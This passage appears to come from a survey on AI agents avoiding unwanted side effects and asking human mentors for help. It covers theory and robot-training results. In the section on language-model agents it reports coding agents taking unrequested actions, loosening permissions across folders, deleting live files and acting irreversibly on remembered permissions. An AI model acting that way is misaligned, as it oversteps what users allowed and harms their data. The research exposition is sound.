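Sometimes every route to a robot's goal changes something the user has not mentioned. Zhang, Durfee and Singh (2020), in *Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints*, let the robot ask about one feature at a time until it finds a safe plan or proves that there isn't one. The robot starts with an estimate of how likely the user is to permit each change and tries to ask as few questions as possible on average.

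In one of their examples, two routes share a feature, which could be a door. One route also crosses a rug and the other moves a box. The chance that the door is free is 0.5, and for the rug and the box it is 0.6 each. A robot that first asks about the rug, because the user is more likely to allow it, needs 2.24 questions on average. A robot that first asks about the door needs

0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 3) = 1.7.

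Half the time the door is locked, and a single question then rules out both routes. If the door is very likely to be free and the rug and box are very likely to be locked, the robot should ask about the rug first, because showing that both routes are closed is then the quickest way to finish. The researchers' algorithms weigh progress both towards finding a route and towards ruling out all of them.

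They ran 200 trials for each setting on 6 × 6 grids with walls and 10 to 14 carpets. Both of their algorithms asked nearly as few questions as the best possible strategy. With 14 carpets, computing that strategy took about 41 seconds per question, while their algorithms took a small fraction of that. On a 10 × 10 grid with 40 carpets, the methods they plotted averaged fewer than ten questions. Neither study limits the number of questions over a long series of tasks, which later theorists tried to do for agents that ask a mentor.

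### Treating the stated reward as evidence

A robot might also work out what its designer meant without asking. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) observe in *Inverse Reward Design* that people write a reward with particular situations in mind. In their example, a designer named Alice wants a robot to reach a target quickly and stay off the grass. She tests it on a map of dirt and grass and doesn't think to mention lava. A robot that takes her reward literally may drive into lava the first time it encounters some.

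Their robot assumes that Alice probably chose a reward that produced good behaviour on her own map. The probability that she would write a given reward is proportional to

exp(β × the true value of the behaviour that reward produces on her map),

where β expresses how good she is at designing rewards. Her map had no lava, so a reward that punishes lava and one that ignores it would have produced the same behaviour there. The robot concludes that she could have meant either.

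The robot also has to plan cautiously. Suppose it considers −10, 0 and +10 equally likely as the value of a lava square, and a detour loses it 2 points. The average value of lava is 0, so a robot that plans using the average drives through the lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues have the robot plan for the worst plausible value, −10, so it takes the detour.

They tested this on maps where 5% of the squares were lava, after training on maps with none. When the robot's sensors labelled each type of terrain, it avoided lava reliably. In a harder version, the robot saw only 50 sensor readings per square, and none of them stood for lava. It still largely avoided lava if Alice had defined her reward directly on those readings. It did much worse when she defined her reward on the output of a classifier that sorted every square into dirt, grass or target. Her reward was no longer a weighted sum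 of the readings. The robot therefore had to find a weighted sum that matched the behaviour she wanted and also work out how uncertain to be about it.

The method takes no extra time from the designer, but the robot has to know which situations she had in mind. The robot also avoids good surprises as well as bad ones. For example, it would steer around a giant pot of gold. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected that robots would eventually need to ask the designer follow-up questions.

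The true reward must also be close to one the robot can represent. If the robot saw terrain only as amounts of red, green and blue, for example, a weighted sum of those amounts probably couldn't express what Alice wants. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) allows rewards that aren't weighted sums, but the robot still needs a set of candidate rewards to choose from.

### Reading wishes from the surroundings

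Even without instructions, a robot can use a clean carpet as a clue about whether it may walk there. In an example from *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020), people can reach a place by crossing a carpet or following a paved path. If nobody has walked on the carpet, people have probably been avoiding it on purpose, and the robot should too.

The idea comes from Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019), in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*. Their robot enters a room where Alice has been living and sees an unbroken vase in the middle of the floor. It considers the ways she could have moved around before it arrived. If she had not cared about the vase, she would probably have broken it by now. The robot looks for the reward θ that makes the present state s₀ most likely:

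θ* = argmax ln p(s₀ | θ).

The robot then adds this inferred reward to the one the person stated, with a weight that sets how much her instructions count. Shah and colleagues compared their method with a robot that follows instructions literally and with two that penalise side effects. One penalises any change to the features it observes, and the other penalises actions that make other situations harder to reach, such as breaking a vase.

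| Test | Literal robot | Penalty for any change | Penalty for lost options | Inference from the room |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walk past a vase without breaking it | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Walk past a moving toy train without breaking it | Fails | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Pick apples with no instructions, given a basket with two in it | Fails | Fails | Fails | Succeeds |
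| Keep a train supplied with batteries, though nobody asked | Fails | Fails | Fails | Succeeds |
| Avoid a vase far from Alice's usual path | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds | Fails |

The robot penalised for any change breaks the toy train on purpose, because a broken train stays where it is. Both penalties also discourage the robot from putting in a battery, even though Alice wants that side effect. A robot that infers her wishes can tell the changes she wants from those she doesn't.

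It fails with the distant vase because Alice would never have gone near it, so the robot learns nothing about what she wants from seeing the vase intact. It works if the robot does not know where Alice started and considers every starting point, since some of her possible paths would then have run into the vase.

The robot also needs to know roughly how long she has been there. It learns little if it assumes too short a time. If it assumes too long a time, it still learns what to leave alone but can miss what she wants done. For example, someone who picks only two apples in 100 steps doesn't seem to care much about apples.

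Shah and colleagues call some of their assumptions unrealistic: the robot knows exactly how its world works, and the researchers chose the features by hand. The method also assumes that people have shaped their surroundings to suit themselves, which isn't always true. Files that nobody has deleted yet look just like files that someone wants to keep. Some things that people value, such as oxygen in the air, don't result from their actions. The preferences the robot infers also usually favour leaving things as they are, while its task requires changing something. Shah and colleagues suggest that the robot could tell Alice about such conflicts and ask her what she prefers.

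### Changes missing from the agent's model

The main weakness of asking about features is that the robot can ask only about features in its model. Zhang and colleagues (2020) assume that the robot already has the list of features and that the person understands it. Suppose the list includes doors but no cat. The robot asks whether it may open the front door, and the user agrees, expecting it to close the door again. The cat gets out, although the robot has followed its rule exactly. Treating a feature as locked when its status is unknown protects only features on the list, and the robot treats everything else as free to change.

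The sensor version of the lava experiment offers a partial answer, because the robot avoided a danger that neither it nor the designer had named. But it did so only because lava gave unusual sensor readings, and an ordinary-looking box with something fragile inside would not.

*Avoiding Negative Side Effects* (2022) describes a robot that dirties a rug by pushing a box across it, because its model leaves out that effect. The article proposes that the robot learn from the user's feedback, or that someone change the environment to prevent the harm, for example by rolling up the rug. Both remedies shift work back to the person, who has to notice what happens to the rug.

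### Language-model agents and unlisted changes

A language-model agent can ask about anything it can describe, so it does not need a fixed list. In *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (2025), the agent infers a user's goals and preferences from ordinary conversation and updates its inferences as the user says more. The researchers tested it on synthetic conversations, used a language model to judge the results, and checked that model's judgments against human ratings.

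Such an agent may still not realise that it needs permission. In an example from *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026), a user asks an agent to clean up a folder of five files: two junk files, two project files, and an old backup of login credentials. The agent should delete only the junk. Under Zhang and colleagues' rule, the backup would be locked because the user never mentioned it.

Coding agents don't apply that rule consistently. The survey *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) reports that, in the benchmark, Anthropic's Claude Code never took unrequested actions when the prompt stated what it was authorised to do. The rate rose to 17.1% when the researchers removed that statement. *SNARE* (2026) found unauthorised actions in 19.51% of harmless tasks across four coding agents and five models. Its scenarios adapt to provoke this behaviour, so the rate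 in everyday use may be lower.

Other agents make changes that their users may not have thought of as separate decisions. *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* (2026) describes agents that, when asked for example to make files accessible to a team, loosen permissions across a whole folder tree. The user has decided who should see those files but may not realise that the agent could open up others too.

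Writing down every limit in advance can also make an agent's work worse. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) gave four coding agents a file of rules and measured how many hidden tests their code passed. The pass rate changed by less than 2.5 percentage points for three of the agents, but fell from 99.0% to 67.7% for OpenAI's Codex CLI. Codex CLI passed every test when given a neutral file, which suggests that the rules caused the drop.

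Language-model agents have trouble inferring people's wishes from their surroundings too. In *Implicit Intelligence*, Sirdeshmukh and Wetter (2026) wrote 205 scenarios that paired simple requests with unstated limits, such as those concerning privacy or irreversible harm, that an agent could discover by exploring. The best of the 16 models they tested passed 48.3% of the scenarios. An agent may therefore fail to look for a limit it could discover, or fail to act on one it finds.

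An agent can also infer too much from what a user allowed before. In *The Memory Trap* (2026), agents first completed a harmless task, such as tidying files, and then carried their memory of it into an unrelated one, such as changing a payment. These memories could lead an agent to act irreversibly without asking the user or checking for problems. The robot in the distant vase example had too little evidence about what Alice wanted, while these agents had evidence about one kind of action and applied it to another.

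Some researchers use general rules instead of a list of features. The household robot in *CATWAY* (2026) must refuse any instruction that would foreseeably damage the home. In *LUDIUS* (2026), a benchmark for household robots, the robot must ask before it throws something away, changes a device's settings or touches anything private. These rules cover objects that nobody has listed, but the agent has to recognise when a rule applies. The coding agent that followed junctions into live files failed to do this.

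A check outside the model can enforce part of this. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) describes one system that gives each tool call only the access it needs and another that blocks actions that are hard to reverse. In the paper's own experiments, none of the small models trained on examples of actions they must not take learned to ask when it was unclear which contact the user meant.

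## What can be proved about an agent that asks a mentor

Zhang and colleagues' robot had a list of everything it might change, and the Road Runner agent could die more than a thousand times while it learned. Several theorists have studied agents with neither advantage. The agent keeps meeting situations it has never seen, and some of its mistakes are permanent, but a person called the mentor will show it what to do whenever it asks. The theorists want the agent to do about as well as the mentor while asking less and less often. They have proved that no method can do this in every environment, but that some methods can under certain conditions.

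### The Heaven or Hell problem

Suppose an agent has two actions it has never tried. One leads permanently to high reward and the other to low reward, and the agent can't tell which is which. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, call this the "Heaven or Hell" problem. The agent has to try one of the actions to get the high reward, but if it picks the wrong one, it is stuck with the low reward.

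*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) uses two example worlds to show that a smarter agent would do no better. In the first world, the agent earns 1 point each time it takes action a, but if it ever takes action b, it falls into a trap and earns nothing from then on. In the second world, the two actions are swapped. The agent has the same information in both worlds before its first move, so any strategy must do badly in at least one of them. Over a million steps, an agent that always takes action a earns every possible point in the first world but misses almost a million in the second. If it tosses a coin for its first move, it misses about half a million on average in each world.

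Most learning theory avoids this problem. Some researchers assume that the agent returns to its starting point after each attempt, or that it can always return to any earlier state. Others score the agent only on what it could still have earned from its current position. By that measure, an agent in Hell gets a perfect score, since all its remaining actions are equally bad. Kosoy points out that learners designed for such settings sometimes explore at random, so they eventually enter every trap they encounter. To do better, an agent needs either advance knowledge or a mentor to ask.

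### What the agent sees and how it is scored

In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) begin with an agent whose only goal is to avoid catastrophe. On each of T steps, it observes an input x, a list of n numbers that describes its situation. It then either chooses an action itself or queries the mentor. A query returns the action the mentor would take, and the agent takes it. The agent doesn't learn why the mentor chose that action or how dangerous the other actions were.

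Each action has a payoff μ between 0 and 1, the probability of avoiding catastrophe on that step if none has happened before. The agent never observes μ, because in practice people find out only whether a catastrophe occurred. The product of the payoffs is the chance of getting through the whole run safely. An agent that takes a million actions, each 99.999% safe, has an average payoff of 0.99999 but only about a 1 in 22,000 chance of avoiding catastrophe.

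Regret compares the agent with the mentor. If πᵐ(x) is the mentor's action for input x and y is the agent's action, then

R = ∏ μₜ(xₜ, πᵐ(xₜ)) − ∏ μₜ(xₜ, yₜ),

where ∏ means the product over all T steps. If the mentor would get through safely with probability 0.99 and the agent with probability 0.95, the regret is 0.04. Plaut and colleagues want the expected regret for the entire run to approach zero as T grows. They also want the number of queries to be "sublinear", which means that the share of steps with a query approaches zero.

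An agent doesn't necessarily become safer as a run goes on, because the designers choose its settings for a run of a given length, and a longer run requires stricter settings from the start. Low regret also gives little assurance of safety if the mentor is reckless. The researchers suggest that it may be better to avoid an application if nobody can act as a nearly always safe mentor for it.

### Why rare questions fail in the worst case

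Plaut and colleagues proved that if the number of times an agent asks its mentor grows sublinearly with the length of the run, its worst-case expected regret approaches 1 as the run gets longer. A regret of 1 means the mentor is certain to avoid catastrophe and the agent is certain to cause one. The result holds even if the agent knows every future input, and even if similar situations carry similar risks.

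In the proof, each input is a random number between 0 and 1, and the agent has two possible actions. The proof divides this range into equal sections and assigns each one a right action, chosen independently. The right action is always safe, while the wrong one is harmless at the edges of a section and most dangerous in the middle. The agent learns nothing about other sections by asking about one, so if it can ask far fewer questions than there are sections, it has to guess almost everywhere.

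For example, if a million steps are divided into 10,000 sections and the agent asks 1,000 questions, at least 9,000 sections have no question in them. The agent therefore guesses wrong on about 450,000 steps. If the danger rises as steeply as the proof allows, each wrong action has, on average, about a 1 in 40,000 chance of causing a catastrophe. The agent's chance of avoiding a catastrophe throughout is then roughly 1 in 77,000, while the mentor would be certain to avoid one.

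An agent that asked once in each section would be perfectly safe after 10,000 questions, but the worst case can always have more sections than the agent has questions. However, narrower sections leave less room for the danger to build up. With a million sections, even an agent that was wrong on every step would have at least a 60% chance of avoiding catastrophe. The proof therefore needs many more sections than questions, but far fewer sections than steps. This is always possible in a long enough run if the number of questions grows more slowly than the number of steps.

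Few real environments switch the right action at random in thousands of places. The theorem rules out a guarantee that holds in all environments, so Plaut and colleagues looked for conditions that exclude the ones where no guarantee is possible.

### Conditions that make a guarantee possible

One condition, which the impossible example already satisfies, is local generalization. For any two inputs x and x′,

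|μₜ(x, πᵐ(x)) − μₜ(x, πᵐ(x′))| ≤ L‖x − x′‖.

The left side is the change in safety if the agent, facing x, copies what the mentor did at x′. The right side is the distance between the two situations multiplied by a constant L. Under this condition, advice from a similar situation is nearly as good as advice about the present one. In an example from the 2025 paper, a 3 mm spot on an X-ray probably carries about the same cancer risk as a 3.1 mm spot. If the risk jumped at exactly 3 mm, a description that treated size as a single number would violate the condition. To satisfy it, the description would need to place the two spots far apart.

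The mentor's policy must also belong to a class that the agent knows and can learn. One measure of how hard a class is to learn is its VC dimension, the largest number of inputs for which the class contains every possible combination of actions. For example, the class of rules that make a car brake whenever an obstacle is closer than some fixed distance has a VC dimension of 1, because no such rule makes the car brake for the farther of two obstacles but not the nearer one. In the impossible example, the VC dimension grows with the number of sections.

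Even a simple braking rule is hard to learn if an opponent always presents the distance about which the agent is least sure. The proof therefore requires inputs to be spread out, so that no region receives more than 1/σ times its share under a uniform distribution. If σ is 0.1, a region that covers 1% of the possible inputs can supply at most 10% of those the agent meets. This restriction is unnecessary if the class of possible rules has a finite Littlestone dimension, which limits how many mistakes an opponent can force on a good learner. Some very simple classes, including braking rules of this kind, have an infinite Littlestone dimension.

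Under these conditions, an algorithm can make both the regret and the share of steps with a query approach zero. It combines a standard learning method called Hedge with a check for unfamiliar situations:

1. Before it starts, the agent makes a finite list of policies that approximates the whole class, and gives each one the same weight.
2. On a small, random share of steps, it queries the mentor and lowers the weight of every policy that would have acted differently.
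3. On the other steps, it picks a policy at random, favouring those with more weight, and notes which action that policy proposes.
4. It searches its stored answers for the most similar situation in which the mentor took the proposed action.
5. If that situation is too far away, or there is none, the agent queries the mentor, follows the answer and stores it. Otherwise it takes the proposed action.

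The search covers both the situation and the action. For example, a medical agent may have seen many patients like the current one, but if the mentor never gave any of them the drug the agent now proposes, the agent still has to ask.

Hedge limits how often the agent disagrees with the mentor, and the distance check limits how much harm each disagreement can do. A stricter distance limit makes mistakes less harmful but makes the agent ask more questions. Without local generalization, a single mistake anywhere could be fatal, and Plaut and colleagues proved that no agent could then succeed with a sublinear number of queries, even with a learnable class and spread-out inputs.

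### High reward without resets

An agent that only avoids catastrophe may not get anything done. In 2025 Plaut and colleagues extended the guarantee to agents that must also earn rewards, in Markov decision processes where the agent can never leave some states and nobody resets it. These processes can have infinitely many states, so the agent may never see the same one twice.

Regret here is how much less total reward the agent earns than the mentor when both start from the same state and then act separately. If the mentor reaches Heaven and the agent ends up in Hell, the agent loses nearly a point on every later step. Its later actions can't make up for this, although they could under the scoring rule that ignores past errors.

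The proof extends a guarantee for an easy problem to a harder one in three stages. The first stage uses an ordinary learner that receives the right answer after every step. In the second, the learner receives the answer on only a random share of steps. If that share is a tenth, the limit on its expected mistakes becomes roughly ten times as high. The third stage adds the check for unfamiliar situations, which gives a guarantee against catastrophe.

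The last stage leaves the algorithm unchanged. The agent never observes payoffs, so its safety guarantee applies to every definition of catastrophe that satisfies local generalization. The researchers choose definitions that capture the difference between the states the agent reaches and those the mentor would reach, and show that the agent's shortfall in reward is at most T + 1 times its safety regret. This result requires a guarantee that covers all the permitted environments, because an agent in one particular environment could still avoid catastrophe and earn very little.

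The 2025 paper also redefines multiplicative regret as the difference between the logarithms of the two products, so it depends only on the ratio of the agent's chance to the mentor's. An agent half as likely as its mentor to avoid catastrophe has a regret of 0.69, whether the mentor's chance is 90% or 2%. Under the earlier definition, the regret would be 0.45 in the first case and 0.01 in the second.

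### How many questions a million steps can require

Both papers give upper limits on the number of queries. In the 2024 paper, with spread-out inputs, expected queries grow no faster than

T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)) × [(d/σ) log T + Dⁿ],

and the regret no faster than (dL/σ) × T^(−1/(2n+1)) × log T. Here n is the number of features that describe a situation, d is the VC dimension and D is the greatest distance between any two situations the agent meets. In the 2025 paper, the limit on queries is

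T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)) × [d + 1/σ + the average of Dⁿ],

and the shortfall in reward grows no faster than L × T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)) × (d log T + 1/σ).

The table keeps only the leading power of T in each query limit and ignores everything else.

| Result | Features | Queries in a million steps | Share of steps | Length of run at which the share falls to 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 2 | 251,000 | 25% | 10²⁰ steps |
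| 2024 | 10 | 720,000 | 72% | 10⁸⁴ steps |
| 2025 | 2 | 100,000 | 10% | 10¹² steps |
| 2025 | 10 | 534,000 | 53% | 10⁴⁴ steps |

At one step per second, 10¹² steps would take more than 31,000 years. If the mentor answered as fast as the overseer labelled Pong frames, 100,000 answers would take about 22 hours and 534,000 would take five days without a break.

These limits are for the worst case, so an agent in an easier environment could ask much less. But the ignored factors also matter, because log T is about 14 at a million steps. If d/σ is at least 1 and the remaining constants equal 1, including log T raises the 2024 limit above a million queries even with two features, so it no longer guarantees any saving. The reward guarantee weakens in the same way. With ten features, the leading power of T alone allows the agent to lose 0.53 points per step, when it can earn at most 1.

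The number of features matters because the mentor's answers have to cover the space of possible situations. If each feature runs from 0 to 1 and each answer covers a cell 0.1 wide, covering the space takes 100 answers with two features and 10 billion with ten. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that the bounds are "only barely sublinear" when there are many features. They suggest giving the agent a set of recorded examples at the start, so that it would not have to cover the whole space with questions.

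### Agents that weigh hypotheses about the world

An agent can also decide when to ask by tracking which hypotheses about the world are still plausible. These agents are Bayesian, meaning they give each hypothesis a probability and update it as evidence arrives.

Kosoy's agent has a finite list of hypotheses, each describing how the world responds to actions and how the mentor behaves. It discards hypotheses that become too improbable. At regular intervals, it picks one of the remaining hypotheses at random, weighted by their current probabilities, and follows the plan that would be best if that hypothesis were true. It takes an action only if every remaining hypothesis allows for the mentor taking that action in the present state, and otherwise lets the mentor act.

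The mentor must never enter a trap and, in every state, must have at least a small chance of taking the best action. A one-in-ten chance is enough, and the agent can eventually outperform such a mentor. Plaut and colleagues also allow an imperfect mentor, but they guarantee only that the agent will do nearly as well as the mentor.

Kosoy's agent hands relatively few moves to its mentor. The limit on that number grows with the fourth root of the planning horizon, which is about 32 for a horizon of a million steps. But the limit also grows with the number of hypotheses raised to the power 1.5, so a list of 100 hypotheses multiplies it by 1,000, to about 32,000, before other factors. The result also requires a finite number of states and a list that includes the true hypothesis, and few real tasks meet either condition.

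*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) allows an infinite list of possible worlds. The agent takes the most probable worlds until the probabilities it assigns them add up to a chosen total, such as 95%. It then picks the plan whose worst result across these worlds is best, much as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' robot plans around lava.

To decide whether to ask, the agent samples one possible world and one model of the mentor, and estimates how well the mentor would do in that world. It lets the mentor act if this estimate exceeds the agent's own worst-case value by a random margin, or if that worst-case value is zero. Cohen and Hutter proved that the probability of asking approaches zero and that the agent's expected reward eventually at least matches the mentor's.

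They also proved that a sufficiently pessimistic agent probably never causes an event that has not happened before. The designers don't have to describe the event or even know about it. The proof uses an imagined world identical to the real one, except that all rewards stop for ever once the event occurs. Until then, the agent can't tell the two worlds apart by observation. If it is pessimistic enough to keep the imagined world in its set, any plan that causes the event has a worst-case value of zero, so the agent chooses another plan or lets the mentor act.

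The chance of failure is at most (1 − β) / (c × w), where β is the share of belief the agent considers, w is the probability it first gave to the real world, and c is how probable it considered the imagined world relative to the real one. If w is 0.01 and c is 0.1, keeping this limit at 1% requires a β of 0.99999. An agent that starts with very many possible worlds may give the real one a probability far smaller than 0.01. Cohen and Hutter suggest that the mentor could act alone at first so that the agent gathers evidence for the real world.

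The same caution applies to harmless or useful events, since the theorem doesn't distinguish good events from bad ones. It protects only against unprecedented events, so if the mentor once causes a catastrophe, the agent may repeat it. Cohen and Hutter proved only what happens in the long run, so their result gives no number to compare with the table. Computing the agent's beliefs is intractable unless its list of worlds is very simple. Ebtekar and Cohen have since proposed another technique that uses an agent's uncertainty to prevent dangerous new actions, according to *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026).

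### A mentor who is wrong or unavailable

Plaut and colleagues assume that the mentor follows a fixed policy, so the same situation always gets the same answer. People who approve requests without reading them don't meet this condition. Kosoy's mentor may act partly at random, but the guarantee no longer holds if the mentor moves into a trap even once.

Cohen and Hutter give a reason to ask the mentor for an action rather than for approval. A person who monitors an agent may fail to recognise a complicated series of actions that leads to disaster, but would be very unlikely to carry out that series by accident. Copying the mentor therefore requires less judgement from the mentor than the Atari scheme required from its overseer, who had to spot each dangerous move.

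An agent can sometimes learn to correct a mentor who makes predictable mistakes. Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues (2026), in *A Query Is Not a Commitment*, use the example of a weather model that follows daily changes well but always forecasts temperatures too high. Before paying for an expert's answer, their agent decides how to adjust it. The agent then sees the true outcome and improves the adjustment. On four streams of test data, this method cost less overall, including the experts' fees, than seven methods that used the answers unchanged.

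Early mistakes in the adjustment can make a useful expert look worthless. If the agent then stops asking that expert, it gets no more answers with which to improve the adjustment, so the method adds a bonus for experts that might still prove useful. The method requires feedback on the true outcome after every step and assumes that no single error is too large, so an agent can't use it to learn that its mentor is wrong about something fatal.

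*Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2025) covers the case where no mentor is available. At each step, the agent either does nothing, which always scores 0, or follows a policy it learned earlier, which can earn at most 1 point but can lose any amount. The policy works well in familiar situations, and its results can change only gradually as the situation becomes less familiar. The agent learns how good the policy is only by using it.

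An agent that always acts on its first step, however strange the situation, can provably have infinite expected regret. Caution can't help either if every situation is very unfamiliar. In a run of 1,000 steps with L = 1, the agent could lose 999 points in a single trial at a distance of 1,000. That is almost as much as it could lose by never acting, so it can't find out whether acting is better without risking a large loss.

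Between these extremes, Liaw and Plaut's algorithm acts only within a trusted region around familiar situations, and stops acting wherever the results so far prove that its policy does harm. Its average regret per step approaches zero if situations are drawn independently from one fixed distribution. People still have to supply a policy that works in familiar situations and an option to do nothing that is always safe.

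### Recognising an unfamiliar situation

The algorithms in both papers by Plaut and colleagues must measure exactly how far the present situation is from earlier ones, though the agent doesn't have to know L or how the features represent a situation. The researchers compare this to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs, which remains an open problem, and say their 2025 algorithm is not ready for practical use. The analysis in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) also relies on a known measure of similarity to generalize from one outcome to another.

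A measure of familiarity can easily leave out what matters. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* notes that image classifiers often tell water birds from land birds by looking for water in the background. A measure based on the background would count a land bird beside a lake as a familiar water bird. Similarly, any measure that ignores where junctions point would count the ones that led a coding agent to delete live files as familiar folders, so an agent with permission to delete similar folders would have no reason to ask.

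*Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh and Nguyen, 2024) tested several ways for an agent to decide when to ask a mentor for help in CoinRun, a video game where the agent is supposed to collect a coin. Agents trained on this game can learn a different goal that gives the same results during training. Asking for help consistently improved their performance when conditions changed. However, agents that relied on their internal state to decide when to ask did so only after they had made mistakes. When the researchers looked into why, they found signs that this internal state didn't represent the coin at all.

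## Robots that a person corrects or answers

The agents in these proofs ask as many questions as their guarantees require, whether or not the mentor has time to answer. Someone supervising several warehouse robots can't always stop to answer, so robotics researchers have built systems in which a person decides in advance how often the robot may interrupt, or how often it may be wrong.

Much of this work began with imitation learning, in which a robot copies a person's recorded demonstrations instead of learning from a reward. Copying fails when the robot drifts into a position the person never visited, because the recordings don't show how to recover. A person can stand by, take over when this happens and add the corrections to the robot's examples. In HG-DAgger, a widely used method, the person decides when to take over, so they have to watch the robot all the time.

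### A budget for interruptions

In *ThriftyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021), the robot decides when to call the person. The person sets a limit on these calls, such as 1% of the robot's time steps, and the robot uses them for situations that are either new or risky.

The researchers measure novelty by training five neural networks on different random samples of the person's actions. The movements the networks generate are similar in familiar situations and differ in unfamiliar ones. The researchers measure risk with another network, which estimates the chance that the robot will finish the task from its present position. The risk is 1 minus that estimate. This measure identifies moments that are familiar but difficult, such as lowering a ring over a peg.

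The budget sets both thresholds. With a budget of 1%, the robot calls for help in any situation that is more novel or riskier than 99% of those it has already visited. The robot recalculates the thresholds after every attempt, so nobody has to tune them by hand. The person then keeps control until the robot's proposed movements are close to theirs and its estimated risk is below the median. With a looser condition, control could pass back and forth every few steps.

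Hoque and colleagues define the burden on the person as

B = C × (L + I),

where C is the number of times the person takes over, L is the time each switch costs and I is the number of actions the person takes on each occasion. The budget limits C but leaves I free.

In the main simulated test, a robot arm had to pick up a ring and thread it over a peg. It started with 30 demonstrations and then trained for 10,000 steps. In two older methods, SafeDAgger and LazyDAgger, the robot calls for help when it predicts that the person would act differently than it would.

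| Method | Takeovers in training | Steps under human control | Success afterwards without help |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeDAgger | 334 | 1,540 | 24% |
| LazyDAgger | 82 | 996 | 48% |
| HG-DAgger (person decides) | 124 | 1,705 | 57% |
| ThriftyDAgger | 84 | 4,153 | 73% |

ThriftyDAgger rarely interrupted the person, but the person still controlled the robot for 42% of the training. By the formula, its burden is 84 × L + 4,153, compared with 334 × L + 1,540 for SafeDAgger. ThriftyDAgger therefore saves effort only if each switch takes the person longer than about ten steps. Some of its higher success may come from the extra human data. Both measures seem to contribute, since success fell to 49% when the researchers removed either one.

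Switching attention to a robot disrupts someone who is busy with other work. Hoque and colleagues asked ten people to oversee three simulated robots at once and to play a card-matching memory game whenever no robot needed them. With HG-DAgger, the participants watched the robots and didn't play.

| Method | Takeovers | Tasks the robots completed | Card pairs found |
|---|---|---|---|
| HG-DAgger | 10.6 | 5.1 | – |
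| SafeDAgger | 22.1 | 3.0 | 17.7 |
| LazyDAgger | 10.0 | 5.1 | 20.9 |
| ThriftyDAgger | 7.9 | 9.2 | 33.0 |

Participants also took fewer actions in total with ThriftyDAgger than with any other method, and reported less frustration and mental load than with HG-DAgger or SafeDAgger. Ten people is a small sample, and each session lasted only 350 steps. On a real surgical robot that had to route a cable around four pegs, ThriftyDAgger succeeded in 12 of 15 attempts without help and HG-DAgger in 10. Both succeeded every time when a person could step in.

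"Risk" here means the risk of failing the task. A robot that knocks over a vase on its way to the peg can still finish, so its estimated risk may stay low. Measuring novelty doesn't reliably catch such dangers either. Xue, An and Yan point out in *Policy Optimization under Imperfect Human Interactions with Agent-Gated Shared Autonomy* that a dangerous place stops being novel after a few visits. In their driving example, a method based on uncertainty estimated little need for help while the car was heading in the wrong direction. A second method, which imitated people's past decisions to take over, requested help when the car was safe, probably because people had been overcautious near hazards.

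Xue and colleagues have the person judge each request for help afterwards, when there is time to think. The person says whether the request was justified and whether their latest turn in control went better than the one before. A separate "gating" agent learns from these answers when to ask for help. The agent performing the task receives a penalty for whatever it did just before a takeover. It doesn't copy the person, so a clumsy helper can't teach it bad habits. The researchers tested this on simulated driving and walking, and some of the helpers were inexperienced.

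### Corrections as experience

Imitation also ties a robot to the skill of the person it copies. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, use corrections as experience from which the robot can learn something better. Their system, HIL-SERL, trains real robot arms in four stages:

1. A person operates the robot by hand to collect about 200 examples of success and 1,000 of failure, which takes around five minutes. A classifier trained on the camera images then supplies the reward, which is positive when the task is complete and zero otherwise.
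2. The person records 20 to 30 demonstrations.
3. The robot practises. The person watches and takes over with a SpaceMouse, a hand-held 3D controller, when the robot gets stuck or heads for a state that is undesirable or impossible to recover from.
4. While the robot practises, a second process updates its behaviour from the stored data and sends it new versions.

The system keeps a demonstration store, which starts with the recorded demonstrations, and a practice store. During training, the robot's own actions go only into the practice store, but when a person takes over, their actions go into both. Each update draws half its examples from each store.

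The person's actions therefore count for more. Suppose the demonstration store holds 3,000 steps, of which 1,000 are corrections, and the practice store holds 30,000 steps, including the same 1,000. The chance that a single draw picks a particular correction is

0.5 / 3,000 + 0.5 / 30,000 = 0.000183.

Each of the robot's own steps has a 0.5 / 30,000 = 0.0000167 chance of being picked for training. The robot trains on each correction 11 times as often as on each of its own steps, without anyone having to label the correction as important.

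A robot trained by imitation treats each correction as the right answer. A robot trained with HIL-SERL learns to estimate how likely an action is to lead to success, and how soon, so it can abandon a person's movement if it finds a better one. It favors faster movements because later rewards count for less. When the robots learned to plug a memory card into a motherboard, each step of a tenth of a second multiplied the value of success by 0.97. Success at the HIL-SERL robot's average time of 4.8 seconds is then worth 0.97⁴⁸, or 0.23, compared with 0.08 at the imitation-trained robot's average of 8.3 seconds.

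Luo and colleagues found that their robot improved faster when people made specific corrections and otherwise let it explore. They warn against repeatedly steering the robot all the way to success, especially early in training. Doing so can make training unstable, because the robot doesn't account for the person's help and overestimates its chances of succeeding from its position.

In tasks where the robot touches things, the researchers also used a controller beneath the learning system to limit how hard it could push. This made random actions safer, so the person didn't have to stop every dangerous movement. Engineers supply this kind of context once, like the helicopter's built-in routine for climbing away from the ground. After the robots had practised on a computer motherboard and assembled it, the computer started up, which suggests that training hadn't ruined the motherboard's delicate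 parts.

### What the robots learned and what it took

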